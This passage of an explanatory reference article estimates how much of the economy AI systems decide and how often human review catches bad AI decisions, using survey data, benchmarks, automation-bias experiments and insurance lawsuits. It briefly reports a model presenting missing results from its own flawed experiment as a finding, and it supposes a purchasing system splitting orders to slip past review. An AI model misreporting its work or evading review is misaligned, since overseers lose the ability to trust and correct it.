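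Consumer spending could also shrink as a share of the economy. If owners saved most of their gains, consumer spending might fall to 50% of GDP while labour's share fell to 30%. Consumers would then direct much less of the economy than they do today, even though pay could cover a comfortable-looking 60% of their spending. The labour share of GDP is therefore a better warning sign than the ratio of pay to spending.

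### When a strike no longer stops production

People can strike or avoid jobs in industries they consider harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect both to stop being effective once employers can use AI workers instead. The extreme case is the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

An economy would need to automate a great deal before it reached that point. Suppose that production depends on 20 essential inputs, such as electricity, water, freight, spare parts and computer chips. Suppose also that each has a 95% chance of running for a year without people, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all 20 keep running is

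0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

So there would be a 64% chance that at least one input still needed people, even though each of them looks almost fully automated. To have a 90% chance that all 20 would run, each would have to reach

0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.995, or about 99.5%.

The leverage threshold here is a 90% chance that every essential input can run without people. To reach it, the chance that each input needs people has to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. The number of inputs is as arbitrary as the 90%, and changing it changes the result. With 50 inputs that each have a 95% chance of running without people, the chance that they would all run is only 8%.

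The inputs are probably not independent, because many industries would rely on the same robots and AI models. Suppose there is a 4% chance that robots still need human mechanics, which would affect every input at once, and each input also has a separate 1% chance of needing people for its own reasons. Each input still has about a 95% chance of running without people, but the chance that all 20 do is now about 79%. If a single breakthrough determined whether all the inputs could run without people, that chance would be 95%. The 36% figure, which assumes independence, therefore probably overstates how safe people's leverage is.

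Bottlenecks also attract investment, because the more the last indispensable workers can charge, the more their employer gains by replacing them. A 95% chance today might not stay at 95% for long once the other inputs were automated.

S is a poor guide to people's leverage because it is an average, and a strike can work even if only one input depends on people. If the 20 inputs have equal weight and AI runs 19 of them completely while people run the last, S is 95%, but the workers in the last one can still stop everything. People could have leverage even at an S of 100% if AI systems picked every option but people still did some of the essential physical work.

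The same bottleneck would do very little to protect workers' incomes. If pay had been spread evenly across the 20 inputs and GDP didn't change, labour's share would fall from 49.6% to about 2.5%. Even if the remaining workers used their position to multiply their pay by five, labour's share would be about 12%, far below the income threshold. The income threshold would therefore probably be crossed first, perhaps by many years.

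The leverage might not help everyone else. It would belong to the people working at the bottleneck, who might prefer higher pay for themselves to a campaign on behalf of the rest of society. An employer that had automated everything else could easily afford to pay them well. A strike would also have to last long enough to matter. If customers hold six months of spare parts and the manufacturer can automate its plant in four, a strike at the plant achieves nothing. A serious estimate for each input would have to specify how long it must run without people and how likely it is to do so.

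### Owners who don't work

Both thresholds treat people as workers, but some people already live without working. AI systems belong to companies, which belong to shareholders. If AI did all the work, the profits would still go to human shareholders, who could spend them as they liked and replace any human or AI manager who ignored their wishes.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a related argument in defence of its proposal for a new kind of corporation for AI agents. It says that the returns from automating labour must go somewhere, and that where they go is a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond. It adds that politics can address losses of influence that aren't about money, since people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

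Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They write that labour's share could go to zero while people still benefited from growth through the capital they own, redistribution or a basic income. But these sources would leave people in very different positions. If labour's share were 5% of GDP and consumers still spent 70%, they would need other sources to fund spending worth at least 65% of GDP. A family with a large portfolio would receive its part as dividends, while a family with no savings would depend on whoever controlled the tax system.

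Millidge replied in 2025 that ownership has not protected past elites, and the usual example is again the English landed aristocracy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the aristocracy lost ground when land became less important than factories, and a landowner who sold some fields and bought railway shares could have kept up. It shows the risk of owning the wrong things, but not that somebody who owned a share of every AI company would lose out in the same way. The people who displaced the aristocracy were also owners, so ownership itself remained very valuable through the industrial revolution.

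A better argument for the reply is that ownership works only while other people or institutions enforce it. Shareholders rely on courts to recognise their shares and on police to carry out the courts' orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property before, but that those states still depended on people, which somewhat limited what they could do. A government whose revenue, administration and police all came from AI would be less limited. It might still respect property out of habit or because the law required it, but shareholders with no other source of power would have little to bargain with if it stopped doing so.

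Owners may also lose effective authority while keeping their property rights. Shareholders in a fully automated company could permanently resemble Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who approves whatever the subordinate proposes. They might still receive good dividends, which would be enough for many of them, but they would have little say over how the company earned the money. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case no shareholder would receive the profits.

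The objection is strongest for large, active owners who understand their companies and can replace the systems that run them. These owners could keep full control even if S were 1. The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else, because if a few thousand shareholders directed a fully automated economy, humans would still be in control but most people would have lost their influence.

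## How much of the economy AI decided from 2024 to 2026

No statistical office publishes S, so an estimate has to start from broader measures. Surveys count the firms that use AI. Usage logs and tests give some idea of how much work those firms do with AI and how much they could hand over to it entirely. Calculating S requires knowing how often AI picks the option and how much money depends on its choice, but very little data covers either.

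### Firms that use AI

In the rich and middle-income countries that report to the OECD (2026), 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The survey covers businesses with ten or more employees and excludes financial services, which probably delegate more to software than most industries do.

American firms report about the same level of use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Such forecasts have recently been accurate. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms predicted in late 2025 that they would soon use AI, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

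Growth in firms' AI use is harder to measure than its level. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Any trend that spans that month therefore combines real growth with the effect of the broader question.

Measured adoption also depends on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right, because employees may use a chatbot that their employer never bought, and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by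 employment. For estimating S, 32% is the better starting point, because a firm with 50,000 staff makes more decisions than one with five.

But a "yes" in these surveys is almost no evidence of how much authority a firm gives AI. A bakery that asks a chatbot to name a new loaf counts the same as a lender whose model approves loans. Many of the smaller firms are probably closer to the bakery. Inc. Arabia's *61 Percent of SMEs Use AI But 76 Percent Remain Early-Stage Adopters* describes an OECD survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which 76% of those using AI were "novices" with basic tools for isolated functions. The survey recruited its respondents online, so the typical small firm may be even less advanced.

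### Work done with AI and work handed over

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that classifies conversations with Claude by how the user and the model divide the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user supplies little beyond the request, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on the task together. Companies build Claude into their own software through Anthropic's API. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude website.

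These shares have not climbed since. In November 2025, 45% of Claude conversations were automation and 52% were augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly again on the website and automation had fallen sharply in the API, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the index. Some of the API's fall may come from how the index counts tasks, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, breaks one job into many small calls and the index labels each as a separate task.

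Automation in this sense also doesn't mean that AI has decision authority. A user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automating the task, even though they read every draft and decide whether to send it.

The June edition has a measure closer to S. Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Websites, games and presentations scored high because they involve many choices, while calculations and translations scored low because the request largely determines the answer. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while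 the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

A better model explains only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points when both products ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. It also means S could rise quickly if people moved their existing work from chat windows to agents, even without any advance in AI.

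S weights decisions by value, and the evidence is mixed on whether people delegate more of the valuable ones. Work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the worst-paid third, so people stay involved in better-paid work. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, says one reason is that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, which makes human direction more valuable there. But the kinds of output that people delegate most also use the most computing power, which tends to rise with the wage for the work.

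Managers make many of a company's larger decisions, but they seem to use Claude mostly for things other than managing. They were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The survey leans heavily towards programmers and frequent users, so management tasks may be even rarer among AI users at large.

Anthropic is an extreme case of delegation, measured by the volume of work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that an employee did. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The ratio of hours doesn't mean that AI made six-sevenths of the company's decisions. An agent can spend a night testing code that an engineer will accept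 or throw away in the morning, and its hours don't show who chose the project.

### Whole projects

Firms would have little reason to hand a job to AI if it could not finish the job to a professional standard. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do so on freelance projects that clients paid for. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered.

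When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure, about 38 of 240 projects, was still the top score on 7 September 2026 (Yanakiev, 2026, *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers*). Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do now.

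A score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI had taken over these professions. Brand and Burnham (2026) object in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The objection is stronger when the tests are used to measure authority rather than automation. An agent that completed all 240 projects would have made thousands of design choices, but other people would have chosen what to commission, written the briefs, set the budgets and decided whether to accept the work.

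Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's recurring tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them against the standard for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October round, the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. One failure shows why nobody could yet let them manage a research budget unsupervised. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models under test.

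*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six newer and older models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is a problem if they review work as well as produce it.

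These averages could make delegation seem further away than it is. A chart that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to check and repair it, so Epoch would delegate almost none of the decision. Once a model reliably meets the standard, that person can immediately become less involved. This has already happened with one simple charting task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. Delegation may therefore increase in jumps, with a long period in which scores improve but people still make nearly all the decisions.

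### Output and jobs

If AI had taken over large parts of the economy's decision-making, there should be some sign of it in what firms produce and whom they employ, most likely in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace either. Writing code is implementation, while releasing a product also requires testing it, deciding that it is ready and having something customers want. We would expect this gap if people still controlled those later steps, but slow testing or weak demand could also cause it.

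Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but they may not have caused it. A chatbot that replaces a worker may also take over some decisions, such as whether a customer gets a $30 refund. We can't tell from employment figures whether chatbots are making these decisions or only reading out the refund policy and passing hard cases to a human.

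In most workplaces the effect on jobs is gentler. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. A company that hires fewer junior buyers may have given their decisions to AI, or to senior buyers who use AI. The interviews cover only Anthropic's customers, who are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most companies.

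### Decisions inside firms

The closest thing to direct observation is a study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries, published in April 2026 by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future. In the applications it examined, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

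Of the five stages, machines had taken over more of the carrying out, while people still did the reviewing. It is less clear who chose among the options. A technician who supervises a packing line may have set its speed that morning, or may be watching software set it. Only the second case adds to S, because the software makes the decision.

Surveys by AI vendors suggest wider delegation. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for workflows with several stages, and 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end. These figures may overstate how much AI decided, because Anthropic sells agents and an end-to-end process can still require a person to approve every expensive step.

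Signatures have the opposite problem. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, the technology executive Tony Bader argues that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He wants companies to record what an AI system ranked, filtered or offered as the default. Those records would also help estimate S.

Trials that put a model in charge of a business avoid some of this ambiguity. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers, while staff from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it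 had paid. A second phase used newer models and made the system check its costs before quoting a price, which mostly ended the losses.

Claude had wide authority over the shop only because the stakes were tiny. Anthropic supplied the money and could close the business at any time. The trial is better evidence of what a company might learn from delegating than of how much companies delegate. The improvement came partly from the kind of procedures any shop imposes on a new employee, so firms may be able to hand over routine trade before models are perfect.

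### Money that software may commit

An agent has more authority if it can spend money than if it can only propose purchases, and payment companies have begun to build systems that let agents spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper give permission in two ways. The shopper can approve a finished basket before the agent buys it, or sign instructions in advance, such as a price limit for concert tickets, and let the agent buy when it finds a match.

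The protocol allows the difference to be recorded, which ordinary card payments do not. But it only shows what agents may do, and doesn't show what they have bought. Official retail statistics don't separate purchases by agents from other online sales, and counting the shoppers a chatbot sent to a website would measure advice rather than authority. Any estimate of how much households delegate therefore has to rest on judgement.

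Financial trading is a much older case. Software places most orders in US share markets, and it often decides the timing, size and price of a trade too quickly for anyone to intervene. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, automated trading and market monitoring was one of two groups of API workflows whose share at least doubled in three months. Many of those workflows only propose investments or keep traders informed, so language models may be coming into use as advisory tools in a business that simpler programs already run.

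People still set the aims and the limits. For example, a fund manager decides to sell $4 billion of futures, and a program decides how. US regulators examined such a sale in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, their report on that day's "flash crash". The program was told to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume normally means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it rose partly because high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. As a result, the program sold faster into a falling market. This proxy failure lasted minutes and ended after the futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds.

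In those five seconds, software applied a rule that people had written beforehand, without anyone deciding to press a button. Halts across the whole US stock market work the same way. They stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. Trading is therefore a precedent for delegating nearly every choice while keeping authority over when to stop. It may not transfer well to areas such as purchasing, because an exchange can see every order and stop them all from one place, whereas a purchasing department's suppliers will already have loaded the goods by the time anyone notices a problem.

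### A range for S

There is good evidence on the share of firms that use AI, fair evidence on the work they hand over to it, and very poor evidence on the choices it makes. Any value of S is therefore calculated from guesses, including the estimate below, which is original to this reference. It weights decisions by the money they commit and divides them into three groups. Household purchases get half the weight because consumers do most of the spending. Business functions that older software already runs, such as placing online advertisements, adjusting online prices, trading, restocking shops and approving small loans, get 5%. All other business and government decisions get the remaining 45%.

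For that last part, AI's share is the product of four fractions.

| Fraction | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in organisations that use AI | 32% | 37% | 45% | Employment-weighted Census figure, raised for growth during 2026 |
| Of those, decisions for which staff use AI | 5% | 15% | 30% | Assumption |
| Of those, work that staff hand over | 30% | 50% | 75% | Range around the Economic Index's automation shares |
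| Of that work, cases where AI picks an option that commits the organisation | 5% | 15% | 40% | Assumption |
| AI's share | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% | Product of the four |

The middle case is 0.37 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%. Combining this with the other two parts gives S.

| Part of the economy | Weight | AI's share, low | AI's share, middle | AI's share, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
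| Functions that older software runs | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Other business and government decisions | 45% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| **S** | | **1%** | **3%** | **6%** |

S was probably between 1% and 6% in late 2026, with 3% as a middle guess. The low and high cases assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. But the weights could also be wrong. If the functions that older software runs should get 10% of the weight instead of 5%, the middle estimate rises to about 5% and the high one to about 10%.

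Most of the total comes from those older systems, some of which barely count as AI. A model that learns which advertisement to show each visitor qualifies, but a fixed rule that reorders screws when stock falls below 500 does not. Without the older systems, S falls to about 0.2% in the middle case and 2% in the high case, which is roughly the share from chatbots and agents. Because that share is so small, S could change little between 2024 and 2026 even though the proportion of firms using AI in OECD countries grew by about 42% in 2025 alone.

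Including advice raises the middle estimate only from 3% to about 4%, assuming staff follow AI's recommendation almost automatically in half of the decisions for which they use it. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that staff use AI for only 15% of decisions by value, even in organisations that have adopted it. If the true figure were 60%, S would be about 8% with advice included, and much of the apparent safety would have come from underestimating how much staff use AI.

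The statistic that would narrow the range most is the fraction of organisations' spending, by value, for which software picked the recipient and the amount. It would replace all four fractions in the first table and the guess about older systems. The Census Bureau could ask about it in its business survey, but a sample of payment records from a few hundred large employers would be much more reliable.

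## When human approval stops being a check

The decision share S includes choices that people approve, so it doesn't measure whether they still control the result. Their control depends on the effective review rate, e, the fraction of bad AI decisions that human review catches and reverses.

### Examining, noticing and overruling

To stop a bad order, a reviewer has to examine it, notice that something is wrong and overrule the system. Let c be the fraction of bad decisions that reviewers examine, d the chance that a reviewer notices the problem after examining one, and o the chance that the reviewer then overrules it. The effective review rate is

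e = c × d × o

and the unchecked share of economic decisions is

U = S × (1 − e).

U is the share of decisions, by value, in which AI picks the option and a bad choice would stand. Since S weights decisions by value, e must too. If reviewers select decisions at random, c is the fraction of all decisions they examine.

One very low factor is enough to make approval useless. If reviewers examine every order (c = 1) and spot nine in ten of the bad ones (d = 0.9), but are willing to overrule only one in fifty of those they spot (o = 0.02), e is 1.8%. Each factor can also fall without any change in the rules: c when orders increase faster than staff, d when experienced buyers leave, and o when disagreement becomes awkward.

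If S is about 3%, the middle estimate for late 2026, U is at most about 3% even if every approval is worthless. If S grows, e will matter much more. With S at 60%, U would be 59% if e were 1.7% and 26% if e were 56%, which are both values from the purchasing department.

### What five reviewers can check

The department's AI system places 10,000 orders a day. Suppose five reviewers each have six hours to check them, or 1,800 minutes in all. If they sign every order, they have 10.8 seconds for each, about enough to read the supplier's name and the total. If they spend six minutes on an order, comparing prices and looking up the supplier's delivery record, they can examine 300 orders, or 3%.

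Assume that a careful reviewer notices 70% of bad orders and overrules the system on 80% of those. If the reviewers choose the 300 orders at random,

e = 0.03 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

If 5% of the orders are bad, there are 500 bad ones a day. The reviewers examine about 15 of them, notice 10 or 11 and reverse about eight. The other 492 go out. AI picks every option in this department, so S is 1 and U is about 98%.

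Signing every order might stop more bad orders than carefully checking a sample. With c at 1 and o still at 0.8, reviewers who notice just over 2% of bad orders in 10.8 seconds would match the careful sample, and a glance could easily catch an order for 50,000 chairs. But with careful sampling, the department also learns how often the system goes wrong. If reviewers find 10 or 11 bad orders among 300 and miss 30% of the bad ones, the manager can estimate an error rate of about 5%. The manager can then repair or suspend the system, which protects far more orders than the eight reversed that day.

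The reviewers can also do much better by choosing which orders to examine. Suppose, as before, that 9,500 small orders average $100 and 500 large ones average $20,000, for a total of $10.95 million. The table assumes that bad orders are equally common at every size, that all the large orders cost the same, and that reviewers spend six minutes on each order they examine.

| Orders examined | Reviewers needed | Share of money examined | e, weighted by money |
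|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 5 | 3% | 1.7% |
| 300 of the large ones | 5 | 55% | 31% |
| All 500 large ones | 9 | 91% | 51% |
| All 10,000 | 167 | 100% | 56% |

The same five reviewers are about 18 times as effective when they start with the most expensive orders. Hiring another 158 reviewers to cover the small orders would add only five percentage points to what nine reviewers could achieve. Even then, e cannot rise above 56%, because reviewers miss some bad orders and let others through.

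If the department reviews only large orders, a system that learned to avoid rejections might split a $20,000 order into 200 small ones that nobody examines, even if nobody intended it to. Moving 30 of the 300 daily reviews to randomly chosen small orders would lower e by only about three points and give the department some chance of noticing the splitting.

### Why reviewers agree with a wrong machine

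The assumed values of d and o may be too generous. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Approving a bad order is an error of commission. If the system fails to order a part, the reviewer may never find out, because nothing arrives for approval.

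In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

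Those final percentages are roughly what d × o would be for decisions that somebody examined. The assumed value in the purchasing example was 56%. With the inexperienced readers' figure instead, random sampling would give the department an e of about 0.6%. But the product was imaginary and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work.

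A pathology experiment found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged for themselves whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports automation bias of about 7% (38 out of 560). This understates how often bad advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases where the advice was good. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

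The timing of the advice may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. The pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. A purchasing department could likewise ask a buyer to choose a supplier before revealing the system's choice. But the buyer would then have to do the whole job, which removes most of the reason to delegate it.

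Explanations are easier to provide but less dependable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they help when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A buyer can quickly verify a quoted price, but verifying that none of 400 suppliers would have been better takes about as long as doing the search.

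### Reviewing the work of language models

Language models may worsen automation bias because their text is fluent and sounds confident, but the evidence for this is still thin. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

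Training seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in which 20 radiology residents assessed written breast-imaging cases alongside a language model's risk estimates. The more senior residents had 0.09 times the juniors' odds of giving in to a misleading estimate. If the juniors gave in half the time, for example, the seniors would have done so about 8% of the time. The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller, but its direction matches the mammogram experiment. This matters for companies that stop hiring juniors, since they would eventually run out of people with enough experience to disagree.

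Doctors using a language model often do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the other, it raised doctors' scores on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found much the same in 2026, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors would have beaten the model if they had corrected its mistakes and left everything else alone. They presumably missed some mistakes and also rejected some good answers, a loss that e does not include.

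Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors, because notes can look the same whether or not it made any.

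An experiment's results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on work like their own. Three other studies of experts doing such work did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. That is good news for hospitals, but a buyer with 10.8 seconds per order and a target for orders cleared may be more like the online workers.

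### Claims denied in about a second

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of their time, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim.

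The history of PxDx shows why a company might make approval so quick, although the system was more than a decade old and had nothing to do with language models. Cigna (2025) denied in court that it was an "algorithm". Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims. Cigna had therefore been paying such claims without looking at them. PxDx let it refuse them almost as cheaply. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million.

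Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. If people with wrongful denials appealed no more often than anyone else, appeals could reverse at most 5% of the mistakes, even if every justified appeal succeeded. Justified appeals could also fail at first. When Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, a second Cigna doctor upheld it. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

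Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in the lawsuit that followed, it also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before approving a denial.

The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm and signed the results. A federal judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The judge wrote that the plan's plain language did not mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button",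 and added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent. Three of the six patients lost their right to challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed their claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

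In a similar case, patients say UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for nursing care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to produce documents on whether it designed the program "to supplant physician decision-making". The company must also disclose how its subsidiary evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. Those records could be the best evidence yet on o, because they may show whether disagreeing with the program hurt anyone's career.

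### What the law counts as a human decision

The Cigna ruling depended on the wording of an insurance plan and a Californian statute. European data protection law has a more general rule, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects on them are serious, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. If "solely" is read literally, an employee who approves a decision with one click and little thought could take it outside the rule. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the British barristers' chambers Cloisters, says that the word "solely" had long caused concern.

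In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her with no explanation at all. SCHUFA would not have to give one if it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

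The Court of Justice's "draws strongly" test closed this gap, and a lender can't avoid the test just by signing the decision. But the court didn't specify how strong the score's influence has to be. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court also left German judges to decide whether national law allows this kind of scoring anyway.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more automated decisions than the old rules, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. A reviewer with an o close to zero should fail the test, but the Act sets no minimum time or rate of reversal.

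Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Such a design allows d and o to be high, but a company could comply with Article 14 and still give its reviewers 10.8 seconds per order. The Act separately requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

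Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first.

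All three European rules protect individuals or cover specified high-risk uses. An AI system that bought $20,000 of steel from the wrong supplier would normally fall outside them. Much of the value in S comes from decisions like that, so U could be high even if the rules worked perfectly.

### How to measure e

Seconds per approval is the easiest measure to collect, since approval software usually records when a reviewer opens and signs each item. It can expose approvals that were too fast for the reviewer to have examined the item, but a long time proves little because the reviewer may have been away. The measure is most useful for estimating c, counting an order as examined only if somebody opened the supporting documents and spent at least, say, a minute on them.

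The override rate, the fraction of AI decisions that reviewers reverse, is also easy to collect and much easier to misread. If b is the fraction of decisions that are bad and f is the fraction of good ones that reviewers wrongly reverse, then

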